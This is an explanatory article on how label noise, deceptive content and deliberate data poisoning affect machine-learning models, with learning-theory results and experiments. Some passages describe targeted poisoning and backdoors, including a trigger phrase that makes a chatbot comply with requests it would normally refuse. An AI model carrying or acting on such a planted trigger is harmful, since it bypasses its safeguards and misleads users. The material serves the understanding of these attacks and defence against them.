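# How noisy, deceptive and poisoned training data affect machine learning models

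## How people's contributions become training data, and how they go wrong

In machine learning, developers build software by fitting a model to a large body of examples, called training data, instead of writing out rules. Much of this data comes from the public, in the form of forum posts, product reviews, encyclopedia edits, captioned photographs and ratings of a chatbot's answers. A user contribution is anything a member of the public supplies that may reach a model. Some contributions are mistaken, some are dishonest, and some are crafted to change what a model learns. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack of this last kind to 2006. The attack targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

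### How a model learns from examples

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and code that uses them to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction for the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", with the last word missing. Early in training, the model's predictions are largely random. Later, it predicts plausible endings such as "right" or "around".

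The usual penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Suppose what camels store in their humps comes up a hundred times in the training text, seventy times with the correct answer, "fat", and thirty times with the popular mistake, "water". If nothing else in the text distinguishes the two cases, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "fat" a probability of 70% and "water" 30%. Real models can also use context, such as the difference in style between a zoology textbook and a joke thread, so their predictions don't just match the overall frequencies. But training on each example still pushes the model towards reproducing it.

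Developers train a chatbot in stages, and user contributions can enter at every stage. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses text mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, and preference tuning moves the model towards answers that people rated higher. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes a model on good responses written by people or existing models, then collects new answers from the model, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

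### Routes from a forum comment to a model

Suppose somebody asks on a public forum what a camel's hump is for, and a well-meaning reader replies that it stores water.

The most obvious route starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. OpenAI states that it may train on public forum posts. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually detailed report on an open language model, lists 22.4 billion tokens of Common Crawl pages in a 100-billion-token mix used after the main run of pretraining. Before archived pages enter a training set, developers put them through curation, which means extracting the text, filtering it and removing duplicates. The comment may drop out at any step. The commenter has little say in this. Site owners decide whether a page accepts comments, and crawler operators and model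 developers decide the rest, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out. The filters don't check facts. They rely on the assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), so a fluent sentence claiming that camels store water in their humps can pass.

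A research team might instead take the comment out of its thread and have people label the emotion it expresses. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, built a collection of 58,000 English Reddit comments this way, with labels for 27 emotions or "neutral". *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports that there were 82 raters, with three or five labelling each comment. A model trained on such a collection learns to connect comments with labels, so it doesn't matter whether a comment is right about camels, but the label can be wrong. If a reader sarcastically answers "great, another camel expert" and a rater labels it as admiration, the rater's error turns a comment made in good faith into a bad training example.

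Fine-tuning sets often consist of questions with good answers, and forum threads already have that format. The comment can also enter the data when a user pastes the thread into a chatbot and asks for a summary. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a user's permission to train on chats covers the entire conversation, including material copied into it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the fine-tuning list for Olmo 3, an open model. In that list, 302,406 of about 2.1 million examples, or one in seven, come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between chatbots and members of the public. Another 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a set of dialogues written by volunteers. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than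 pretraining corpora, so a single bad example makes up a much larger share of the data.

Developers also use votes to train preference models, which predict which of two answers people would rate higher and supply the scores for preference tuning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) scores answers from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer. An answer with negative votes gets −1. If our camel reply had 15 upvotes and a correct rival had 3, they would score 4 and 2, and the pair would go into training with the wrong answer marked as better. *WorldPM* (2025) uses a simpler rule for StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, comparing upvotes minus downvotes. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the Stanford Human Preferences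 dataset contains 385,000 Reddit comparisons and counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later than its rival and still scored higher. This accounts for the extra time the earlier comment had to collect votes but, like the other two rules, doesn't separate popularity from accuracy.

People also rate the chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

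### Why retrieval is not training

The last route is retrieval, in which software looks up documents when a user asks a question and the model's parameters don't change. Many chatbots can search the web, and a question about camels may trigger a search. The software fetches a few pages, perhaps including the forum thread, and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then uses this input to write its answer. Another user, whose search finds a zoo's website, may get the right answer a minute later.

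News reports often use "poisoning" both for pages planted in training data and for pages planted for a chatbot to look up. NIST defines poisoning attacks as attacks during the training stage, which excludes the second kind. If the forum deletes the camel reply, its influence through retrieval ends once the search tool stops serving an old copy. An error learned in training stays in the model's parameters until the developer retrains the model, and it can surface in answers that don't link to the thread. But a single page can have more influence through retrieval, because the model may have only a handful of pages to draw on.

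A chatbot can draw on the same website through training or through live search. OpenAI's documentation lists GPTBot, which collects pages that may go into training; OAI-SearchBot, which supports search; and ChatGPT-User, which may open a page when a user asks a question. Site owners can allow or block GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot separately through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Those instructions may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user triggers each visit. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. An outsider who sees a chatbot repeat a planted claim therefore cannot tell from the crawler's visit alone whether the claim came from training or search. Asking again with search switched off helps somewhat, because if the error persists, the model either learned it in training or made it up.

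### Noise, deception and poisoning

Noise means unintended errors in the data. Some of these errors are random and independent from one example to the next. One rater might accidentally label a cheerful comment as anger, while another labels a different one as fear. Because such mistakes differ, they tend to cancel out. Systematic errors add up because they are all biased in the same direction. For example, nearly everyone who is wrong about what camels store in their humps says "water". Unclear instructions can also cause systematic errors, if they lead all the raters to label sarcasm as admiration.

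Content is deceptive if its author knows it is false or misleading, whoever it is aimed at. For example, a hotel owner who praises his own hotel in reviews under invented names wants to fool travellers and may never have thought about language models, but a crawler still saves his reviews.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Zhang and colleagues study a current example, Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. They also study crawler tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits are meant to use up the crawler's time and bandwidth, so they are poisoning only if the operator also intends the pages to affect a model. Poisoning does not require false labels. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not their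 labels. For example, attackers may submit files to a malware-sharing service, where antivirus software labels them.

All these categories except random and systematic error depend on the author's intent, which the training procedure cannot observe. A label that an attacker flipped on purpose looks identical in the data to one that a tired rater got wrong. Intent is therefore a poor guide to harm. A sincere mistake that a thousand people repeat in their own words pushes the model in the same direction a thousand times, so it can do more harm than a lie that appears once. The varied wording matters because curation removes near-duplicates. It may reduce a thousand pasted copies to a few, but it is likely to keep a thousand paraphrases. A single lie is most likely to influence the model on a subject that the rest of the training text hardly mentions, because few other examples compete with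 it.

### What poisoners aim for, and how to count poison

Some poisoners want to lower a model's overall quality. NIST calls this availability poisoning and cites early work on spam filters, in which researchers wrote spam full of long runs of words from ordinary mail, so that a filter trained on it would start to block legitimate messages. Routine accuracy tests usually detect this kind of damage. The attack is also difficult, because the attacker has to change the model's behaviour on a large fraction of inputs.

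Others want to change what a model claims on one subject, or which product it recommends. Security researchers call this a targeted attack. Graf and colleagues describe an adversary who wants to reach a future model's users by getting the model to repeat particular claims, narratives or recommendations. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) argues that targeted attacks need less control over the training set and are therefore easier to carry out. They are also harder to notice because, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) observes, the system seems to work for most users.

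A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern. In the first image backdoors, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels so that the classifier would connect the patch with the new label. In a chatbot, the trigger could be an odd string of words that makes it produce gibberish or comply with a request it would normally refuse. The model will look normal in tests that never include the trigger.

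*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) uses these three categories, and NIST took its own classification from the same line of work. The categories overlap. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* treats backdoors as a type of targeted attack, and Graf and colleagues classify a model that answers certain phrases with nonsense as degraded quality, although the mechanism is a backdoor.

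The poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents in the training data. The poison rate is the share of the data that is poisoned, and it depends on whether the data is measured in documents or tokens. If an attacker places a 50-token comment on 100 of a million web pages, each 1,000 tokens long, the poison count is 100 documents. The poison rate is 0.01% of documents but only 0.0005% of tokens, because the comment makes up a twentieth of each affected page. Graf and colleagues measure the rate in tokens in their training experiments. If the developer then adds nine million clean pages, the count stays at 100 and both rates fall to a tenth. An attack that needs a fixed rate therefore requires more poisoned documents against large models, which are usually trained on more data, while an attack that needs a fixed count does not.

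### What each kind of evidence can show

Learning theory can prove what follows from an assumption, such as that errors are independent, but it cannot establish that the assumption holds on a real forum. Controlled experiments come closer to real systems. Researchers train otherwise identical models with and without the bad data, so they can attribute the difference in behaviour to the data. However, they normally put the bad examples straight into the training set, skipping the crawl and the filters, and often use models much smaller than commercial ones. Measurements of crawls and training sets show how much bad data gets through, but not how it affects a model. Graf and colleagues therefore did both kinds of work, first estimating how many planted comments would get through and then training models on known amounts of poison. Cases from public use involve real systems, but outsiders can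 seldom inspect the training data, and without it they may be unable to tell whether the model learned a false claim, retrieved it or invented it.

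## What learning theory predicts about errors in training data

Suppose the owners of a forum hire raters to label some comments as abusive or acceptable, and a developer uses the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts comments into those two categories. Some of the labels are wrong. Researchers can use learning theory to work out how accurate the classifier can still become, which depends more on how the errors are distributed than on how many there are.

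### Errors that strike at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed the mildest case. Every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the comment and whatever happened to the other labels, and η is below one half. Let *d* be the classifier's true error, meaning the share of comments on which it differs from the correct label. The developer can't observe *d*, only how often the classifier disagrees with the raters. They disagree if the classifier is wrong and the rater right, which has probability *d*(1 − η), or if the classifier is right and the rater wrong, which has probability (1 − *d*)η. If both are wrong, they agree. So

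measured error = *d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + (1 − 2η)*d*

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower measured error. With η = 0.2, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 10% have measured errors of 23% and 26%, and a perfect classifier has a measured error of 20%.

Noisy labels increase the amount of data needed. They shrink the five-point gap between the two classifiers to three points, so the developer needs a more precise measurement to tell the classifiers apart. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples as with clean labels. That is 2.8 times the data at η = 0.2 and 25 times at η = 0.4. At η = 0.5 the labels are random, and no amount of data is enough.

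The developer doesn't have to know η beforehand. The correct rule disagrees with the raters at a rate of η, and every other rule disagrees more often. So if the correct rule is one of the candidates, the lowest disagreement rate among them is an estimate of η.

Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible, even for very simple kinds of rule. Developers therefore train on smoother penalties, such as the −log *p* used for language models, and the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to these. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a result by Long and Servedio in which standard training methods applied to simple classifiers ended up close to random guessing under exactly this kind of noise. It also lists safe penalties, whose values for the two possible labels always add up to the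 same constant. Counting mistakes has this property because any prediction is wrong about exactly one of the two labels, but the −log *p* penalty doesn't.

As in the camel example, a flexible enough model trained with −log *p* learns the proportions in its data. At η = 0.2, it gives a comment that is certainly abusive an 80% probability of being abusive. A classifier that picks the likelier label therefore still gets the comment right, despite the random errors in its training data. A chatbot, however, often samples its next token from the probabilities it has learned, and then it repeats an error about as often as the error occurs in comparable training text.

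### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose that hurried raters miss 40% of the abusive comments but never flag an acceptable one. If a tenth of all comments are abusive, only 4% of the labels are wrong, compared with 20% in the example above, yet these errors change what the classifier learns.

The classifier makes its mistakes on ambiguous comments. Let *q* be the probability that a comment with a given wording is abusive. The classifier should flag the comment if *q* is above 0.5. But a rater labels it abusive with probability 0.6*q*, which exceeds 0.5 only if *q* is above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A comment with a 70% chance of being abusive gets the label "abusive" only 42% of the time, so the classifier doesn't flag it. More data doesn't help, because it only brings the classifier closer to the wrong cut-off. The classifier still flags clear-cut abuse, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. But if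 the raters missed over half of the abusive comments, "acceptable" would be the more common label even for the worst of them, and the classifier would never flag anything.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general formula. If raters mislabel a share ρ₊ of the abusive comments and a share ρ₋ of the acceptable ones, the cut-off moves to

(½ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

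When the two shares are equal, this comes to ½, which is why symmetric errors leave the cut-off where it was.

With one-sided errors of this kind, the classifier still ranks comments correctly from least to most suspicious, because the probability 0.6*q* rises with *q*. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting telescope signals, makes the same observation and concludes that the only difficulty is finding the right cut-off. In the forum example, the developer should flag a comment once its learned probability passes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

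Natarajan and colleagues build the correction into training, in two alternative ways. The simpler one gives mistakes different weights: here, 0.7 for a mistake on a comment labelled abusive and 0.3 for a mistake on one labelled acceptable. The other changes the penalty itself. Write ℓ(+) for the penalty that a prediction would incur if the comment were abusive and ℓ(−) for the penalty if it were acceptable. The corrected penalties are

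- for a comment labelled abusive: [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(+) − ρ₊ℓ(−)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)
- for a comment labelled acceptable: [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ(−) − ρ₋ℓ(+)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0, these become [ℓ(+) − 0.4ℓ(−)]/0.6 and ℓ(−). An abusive comment gets the first penalty 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The average is ℓ(+) − 0.4ℓ(−) + 0.4ℓ(−) = ℓ(+), the penalty a correct label would produce. On an artificial dataset, the two methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

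To apply either correction exactly, the developer has to know both error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck in practice, since earlier methods mostly assumed the rates or needed some clean or repeated labels to estimate them. Natarajan and colleagues tune the rates by cross-validation, trying different values and checking the results on data held back from training. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) estimates them from the noisy data alone. In the forum example, raters label even an unmistakably abusive comment acceptable 40% of the time, and they label more doubtful comments acceptable more often. The lowest share of acceptable labels for any kind of comment is therefore an estimate of ρ₊.

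This assumes that raters miss blatant abuse as often as subtle abuse. They probably miss subtle abuse more often, in which case the estimate from blatant cases is too low and the correction is too small.

### Errors that depend on the content

Angluin and Laird gave an example of how errors can mislead a learner when their rate varies with the content. Two items, *a* and *b*, both belong in a category. Item *a* makes up 10% of the data and has the wrong label 60% of the time. Item *b* makes up the other 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. Overall, fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The correct rule, which includes both items, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that leaves out *a* disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreements picks the wrong rule.

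The same thing can happen at a much lower average error rate. Suppose 5% of the forum's comments are sarcastic, and raters mislabel 60% of those but label everything else correctly. Only 3% of all labels are wrong. A classifier that can recognise sarcasm will still learn the majority label for sarcastic comments, which is the wrong one. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same raters would only reinforce the mistake. An average error rate is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's quality unless errors are spread evenly.

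### Why votes work, and when they stop working

A common remedy is to have several people label each example and take the majority. Suppose five raters work independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 94.2%

If two of the five raters collude and always vote for the wrong label, the majority is right only when all three honest raters are right, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51.2%. The vote is then much less reliable than a single honest rater. The damage comes mainly from the coordination, since the majority would still be right 82.4% of the time if the two bad raters flipped coins instead.

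Majority votes can fail even when every rater is honest. If the same 20% of comments mislead all five raters, the majority will be right 80% of the time, no better than one rater. The errors would also be hard to notice, because the raters would never disagree.

Voting is also an expensive way to deal with independent errors. To match 1,000 perfectly labelled comments, the developer needs about 2,800 comments with one label each. Five votes per comment reduce the error rate to 5.8%, so about 1,280 comments are enough, but they require 6,400 labels. If unlabelled comments are plentiful, labelling more of them once is cheaper. Repeated labels still help show where raters disagree.

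### Errors chosen by an attacker

In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a worst-case model in which an attacker controls a fixed share of the training examples. The attacker can choose both the content and the labels of those examples, and knows the correct rule and everything the learning software has done so far. Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that, for almost any learning problem, a true error below ε requires the malicious share to be smaller than ε/(1 + ε). For an error below 10%, the share must be smaller than about 9.1%.

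The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. In a simplified version, a forum collects 1,000 honestly labelled comments, 100 of which contain a new slang word. The word is abusive on this forum, and the raters label those 100 comments abusive. An attacker adds 100 comments that contain the word and labels them acceptable. On a second forum, the word is harmless, so the raters label the 100 comments acceptable, and the attacker adds 100 labelled abusive. Both developers end up with 1,100 comments, including 100 that contain the word and are labelled abusive and 100 that contain it and are labelled acceptable. No software can determine from the data which forum it came from, so any way of classifying the word will be wrong on one of them. The mistake affects 10% of honest comments, and the attacker has supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%.

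More data and faster computers don't overcome this limit, because the examples supporting each side of the conflict increase together. If the errors were random, at a similar rate of 10%, the developer could reach any accuracy with only about 1.6 times as much data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes it as well known that learners can cope with random noise at any rate safely below one half, while an adversary's noise rate essentially determines the lowest error they can achieve.

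The limit assumes an attacker who can watch the training software at work, which few real attackers can do. Even so, it is close to what a learner can achieve. Kearns and Li show that, for a finite set of rules and enough data, a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with the data reaches error ε if the malicious share is below ε/4, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing. For a 10% error, the tolerable share is therefore between 2.5% and 9.1%. The limit also holds when such errors don't come from an attacker, and Kearns and Li mention faulty transmission equipment as another source.

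These results concern a classifier's overall error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work didn't consider attackers who want to cause mistakes on particular inputs. The slang example suggests how little poisoned data such an attack could need. If the word appears in only 10 of a million honest comments, 10 contrary examples are enough to balance them. The developer may well meet a target of 99% overall accuracy and still have a classifier that is wrong about the word every time.

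### How harm grows with the poison rate

The results so far concern classifiers that choose between two labels. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how quickly a language model gets worse at predicting clean text as the poison rate rises. They measure this by the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

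According to a standard argument, small amounts of poison should do very little harm. The training penalty can be pictured as a bowl with the clean model at its lowest point. A small share of poisoned data shifts the lowest point sideways by a distance proportional to the poison rate. Near the bottom, the bowl's height rises with the square of the distance from the lowest point. Harm should therefore grow with the square of the poison rate, so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the harm. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the penalty varies smoothly and the clean model is at a proper minimum.

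Their own training runs don't follow the square law. They trained pairs of language models, similar in design to the open Olmo models, that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and schedule. In one model of each pair they corrupted a set share of the pretraining tokens. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

harm ≈ *C* × (poison rate)*ᵃ*

with an exponent *a* that wasn't a whole number.

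The value of *a* varies with training time and model size. It drifted during the training of a model with 774 million parameters, and both *a* and *C* were higher in larger models when Halder and colleagues compared them at a standard training length. In their account, *a* is close to 1 early in training, then falls towards 0 in smaller models and rises to between 1 and 2 in larger ones. They separately measured a tail exponent of about 0.33 in a model with 168 million parameters. Putting this into the simplest version of their formula gives a rough estimate of the later value in larger models, *a* ≈ 1.14, which illustrates the theory but is not fitted to the perplexity data.

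An exponent below 2 means cleaning up the data reduces harm more slowly than the square law predicts. Suppose a poison rate of 1% raises perplexity by 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, the square law predicts an increase of 0.05%. With *a* = 1.14 the increase would be about 0.36%, and with *a* = 1 it would be 0.5%, ten times the square law's prediction.

Extending the curve to much lower poison rates would be risky, however. Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for arbitrarily small amounts of poison and call for more experiments in that range. They were interested in overall quality, so they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do. Some of those studies suggest that a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples. That is a different kind of effect, and it could leave perplexity almost unchanged.

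The proposed explanation for the fractional exponent begins with rare, extreme examples, which carry some of the useful information in data. A learner can limit the influence of these examples, which keeps out poison but also discards information. The best limit depends on the poison rate, and this dependence breaks the smoothness that the square law requires.

Halder and colleagues work this out exactly for a simplified statistical model in which each example provides information about one feature. When clean examples are scarce, most features receive no poisoned examples, but a single one can make the model's estimate of a feature badly wrong because there is little clean data to outweigh it. When clean examples are plentiful, every feature receives some poisoned examples, but clean ones far outnumber them. For one typical setting of the model, the exponent is 0.5 with scarce data and 1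 with plentiful data, and simulations matched both values.

It is still a hypothesis that this simplified model extends to language models. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has the same effect as limiting extreme examples. Training quickly settles the directions in parameter space that strongly affect the penalty, but takes very long to settle those that barely affect it, and poison can push the model a long way along these weakly determined directions. To obtain the power law, they must assume that the weakly determined directions follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, that the influence of poison across them also follows a power law, and that real training runs last about as long as the theory requires. They have some numerical evidence for the first assumption from the 168-million-parameter model, but they say parts of that analysis were unreliable.

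A simpler explanation may also account for part of the data. Developers usually stop training before a model reaches the minimum of its loss, and away from the minimum, harm grows in direct proportion to the poison rate. Over a limited range of rates, a mixture of proportional and squared growth can look like an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues include the proportional term in their theory but argue that it can't explain the exponents of the stronger models.

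### Errors from clean data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model can be expected to make some errors after pretraining even if every statement in the training text is true. So we can't infer from these results that a chatbot's false statement is a sign of bad training data.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some false, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random false ones. The rate at which the model generates false statements is at least

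2 × (the classifier's error rate) − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at that threshold, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is small as well, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never gives somebody's birthday, there is no pattern from which to infer it, so the classifier can't separate the true date from the others. A high error rate for the classifier then forces a high error rate for the model.

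The share of training data made up of facts that appear only once is a standard estimate of how much is missing from the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining.

A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training text, but it would then be a poor model of language. Later training can teach it to express uncertainty more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to train models this way, because most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the score. They also expect real training text, with its mistakes and half-truths, to produce more errors than their minimum.

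"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Answers that vary like this look like guesses. If a chatbot kept giving the same wrong date, a false statement in its training text would be a more plausible cause, although a model can also make the same guess repeatedly.

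## Experiments with unintended errors: wrong labels, junk text and machine-written text

The theory of label noise assumes that a learner picks the best rule from a set of candidates. Neural networks, which most current image and language software uses, have so many parameters that they can also memorize individual training examples, including those with errors. Researchers working on image classifiers first measured how much harm this does.

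### Networks that memorise errors and still learn

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. The networks still fitted the training labels perfectly. One of them then classified only 9.8% of new pictures correctly, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 86% when it was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network reproduced 95% of the random labels. A high score on the training data is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct.

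When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and their error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels. The error reached the level of guessing only as that share approached 100%. The networks evidently learned from the remaining correct labels while also memorising the wrong ones.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) that networks could tolerate far more noise if the number of correct labels stayed the same. They kept every correctly labelled picture and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled digits for each correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 labels in every 101 were correct. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% accuracy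 with ten random labels for each correct one.

This works because the correct digit is still the most common label. It appears about 11 times in 101, while each of the nine wrong digits appears about 10 times. Within each training batch, the adjustments caused by wrong labels roughly cancel out, leaving a small adjustment towards the correct answer. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with enough data, certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of categories. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and the hardest MNIST test had 89% wrong labels.

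Noisier labels require more training data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The whole training set therefore grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, or 23-fold. This is close to the increase expected from learning theory. The correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51, and if the data needed grow with the inverse square of that lead, they should grow about 21-fold.

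Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors towards one particular wrong digit. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the favoured wrong digit was almost as common as the correct one. A moderate skew is harmless in this setting, provided that the correct label stays slightly more common than any wrong one for every kind of picture. In another test, they added randomly labelled pictures from a different collection, which did about half as much damage as mislabelled pictures from the same collection. Images of pure static did no damage.

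A network can store thousands of wrong labels and still classify new pictures well, partly because networks often learn simple patterns before they fit the noise, as *Memorization in image classification* (2026) notes. The same paper reports that networks trained on identical random labels agree on the training pictures but differ substantially on new ones, so a memorised label does little to determine how a network classifies other pictures. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that when training also used altered copies of each picture, a common practice, networks trained on random labels still learned useful visual features and fitted the random labels only in their last layers.

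The second set of experiments also kept all the correct labels, whereas randomising a label in the first set usually removed a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Errors also occur in the test sets that researchers use to score models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used software to flag suspicious labels, then paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

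Label errors can change which model looks best. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 outperformed the larger ResNet-50 once the prevalence of originally mislabelled pictures rose by 6%. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the systematic errors in the labels more closely.

Wrong labels in a test can make the less accurate network score higher. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures, 60 of them mislabelled. Network A gets 880 of the other 940 right and reproduces 40 of the wrong labels, so its official score is 92%. Network B gets 890 right and reproduces only 10 of the wrong labels, so it scores 90%. If A names the true category for 10 of the 60 mislabelled pictures and B does so for 40, their real accuracies are 89% and 93%. A scores higher on the official test because it learned the same mistakes from the training data. Random errors in the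 test labels would be much less likely to favour either network.

### Gibberish in pretraining text

Web crawls pick up a lot of meaningless text, such as pages decoded with the wrong character set. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on web text in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the data consisted of random tokens. The loss on clean text (the average −log *p* penalty) rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. On four text-classification tests, the model trained with 20% noise did as well as the one trained without noise.

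Their explanation is that gibberish and ordinary text almost never share a context. "Camels store water" and "camels store fat" compete because they continue the same sentence differently. A page of random tokens doesn't continue that sentence at all, so it uses up training time and some of the model's capacity but otherwise leaves the model's predictions for ordinary text mostly unchanged.

However, loss on clean text may not reflect all of the harm. In another run, Ru and colleagues drew 5% of the data from a narrow band of the vocabulary. This model had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% evenly spread noise, but its average accuracy on the classification tests was about 1.4 percentage points below the clean model's. The accuracy gap disappeared when they put a more flexible classifier on top of the model, so the damage was small.

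Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found that noise can cause a more serious problem, in which the loss stops falling during training, rises sharply and doesn't recover. This can waste an expensive run. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting 20 times with different random seeds. Only runs with noise failed this way, and the failure rate rose with the share of noise and the size of the model. Depth, the number of layers, mattered more than width. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs when 5% of its tokens were noise.

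The type of noise explains part of the disagreement with Ru and colleagues. The most harmful noise consisted of five different tokens inserted at random points in otherwise normal documents, and it made almost no difference whether those tokens were common or rare. Noise drawn from all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary was much less likely to make training fail. Hash codes are a real example of noise from a small vocabulary, because they use only digits and a few letters. Inserting the noise into documents also removes the separation that Ru and colleagues rely on, because the model has to predict ordinary words from contexts that contain gibberish.

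Developers can prevent these failures without removing all the noise. The failures involve attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In the failed runs, some attention scores had grown very large, though not as large as in runs that failed because the model's parameters changed too much at each step. QK-layernorm, a standard technique for limiting these scores, prevented every failure in a 540-million-parameter model, even at a noise share of 70%, where all 20 runs had failed without it. Cleaning the data still gave the lowest loss.

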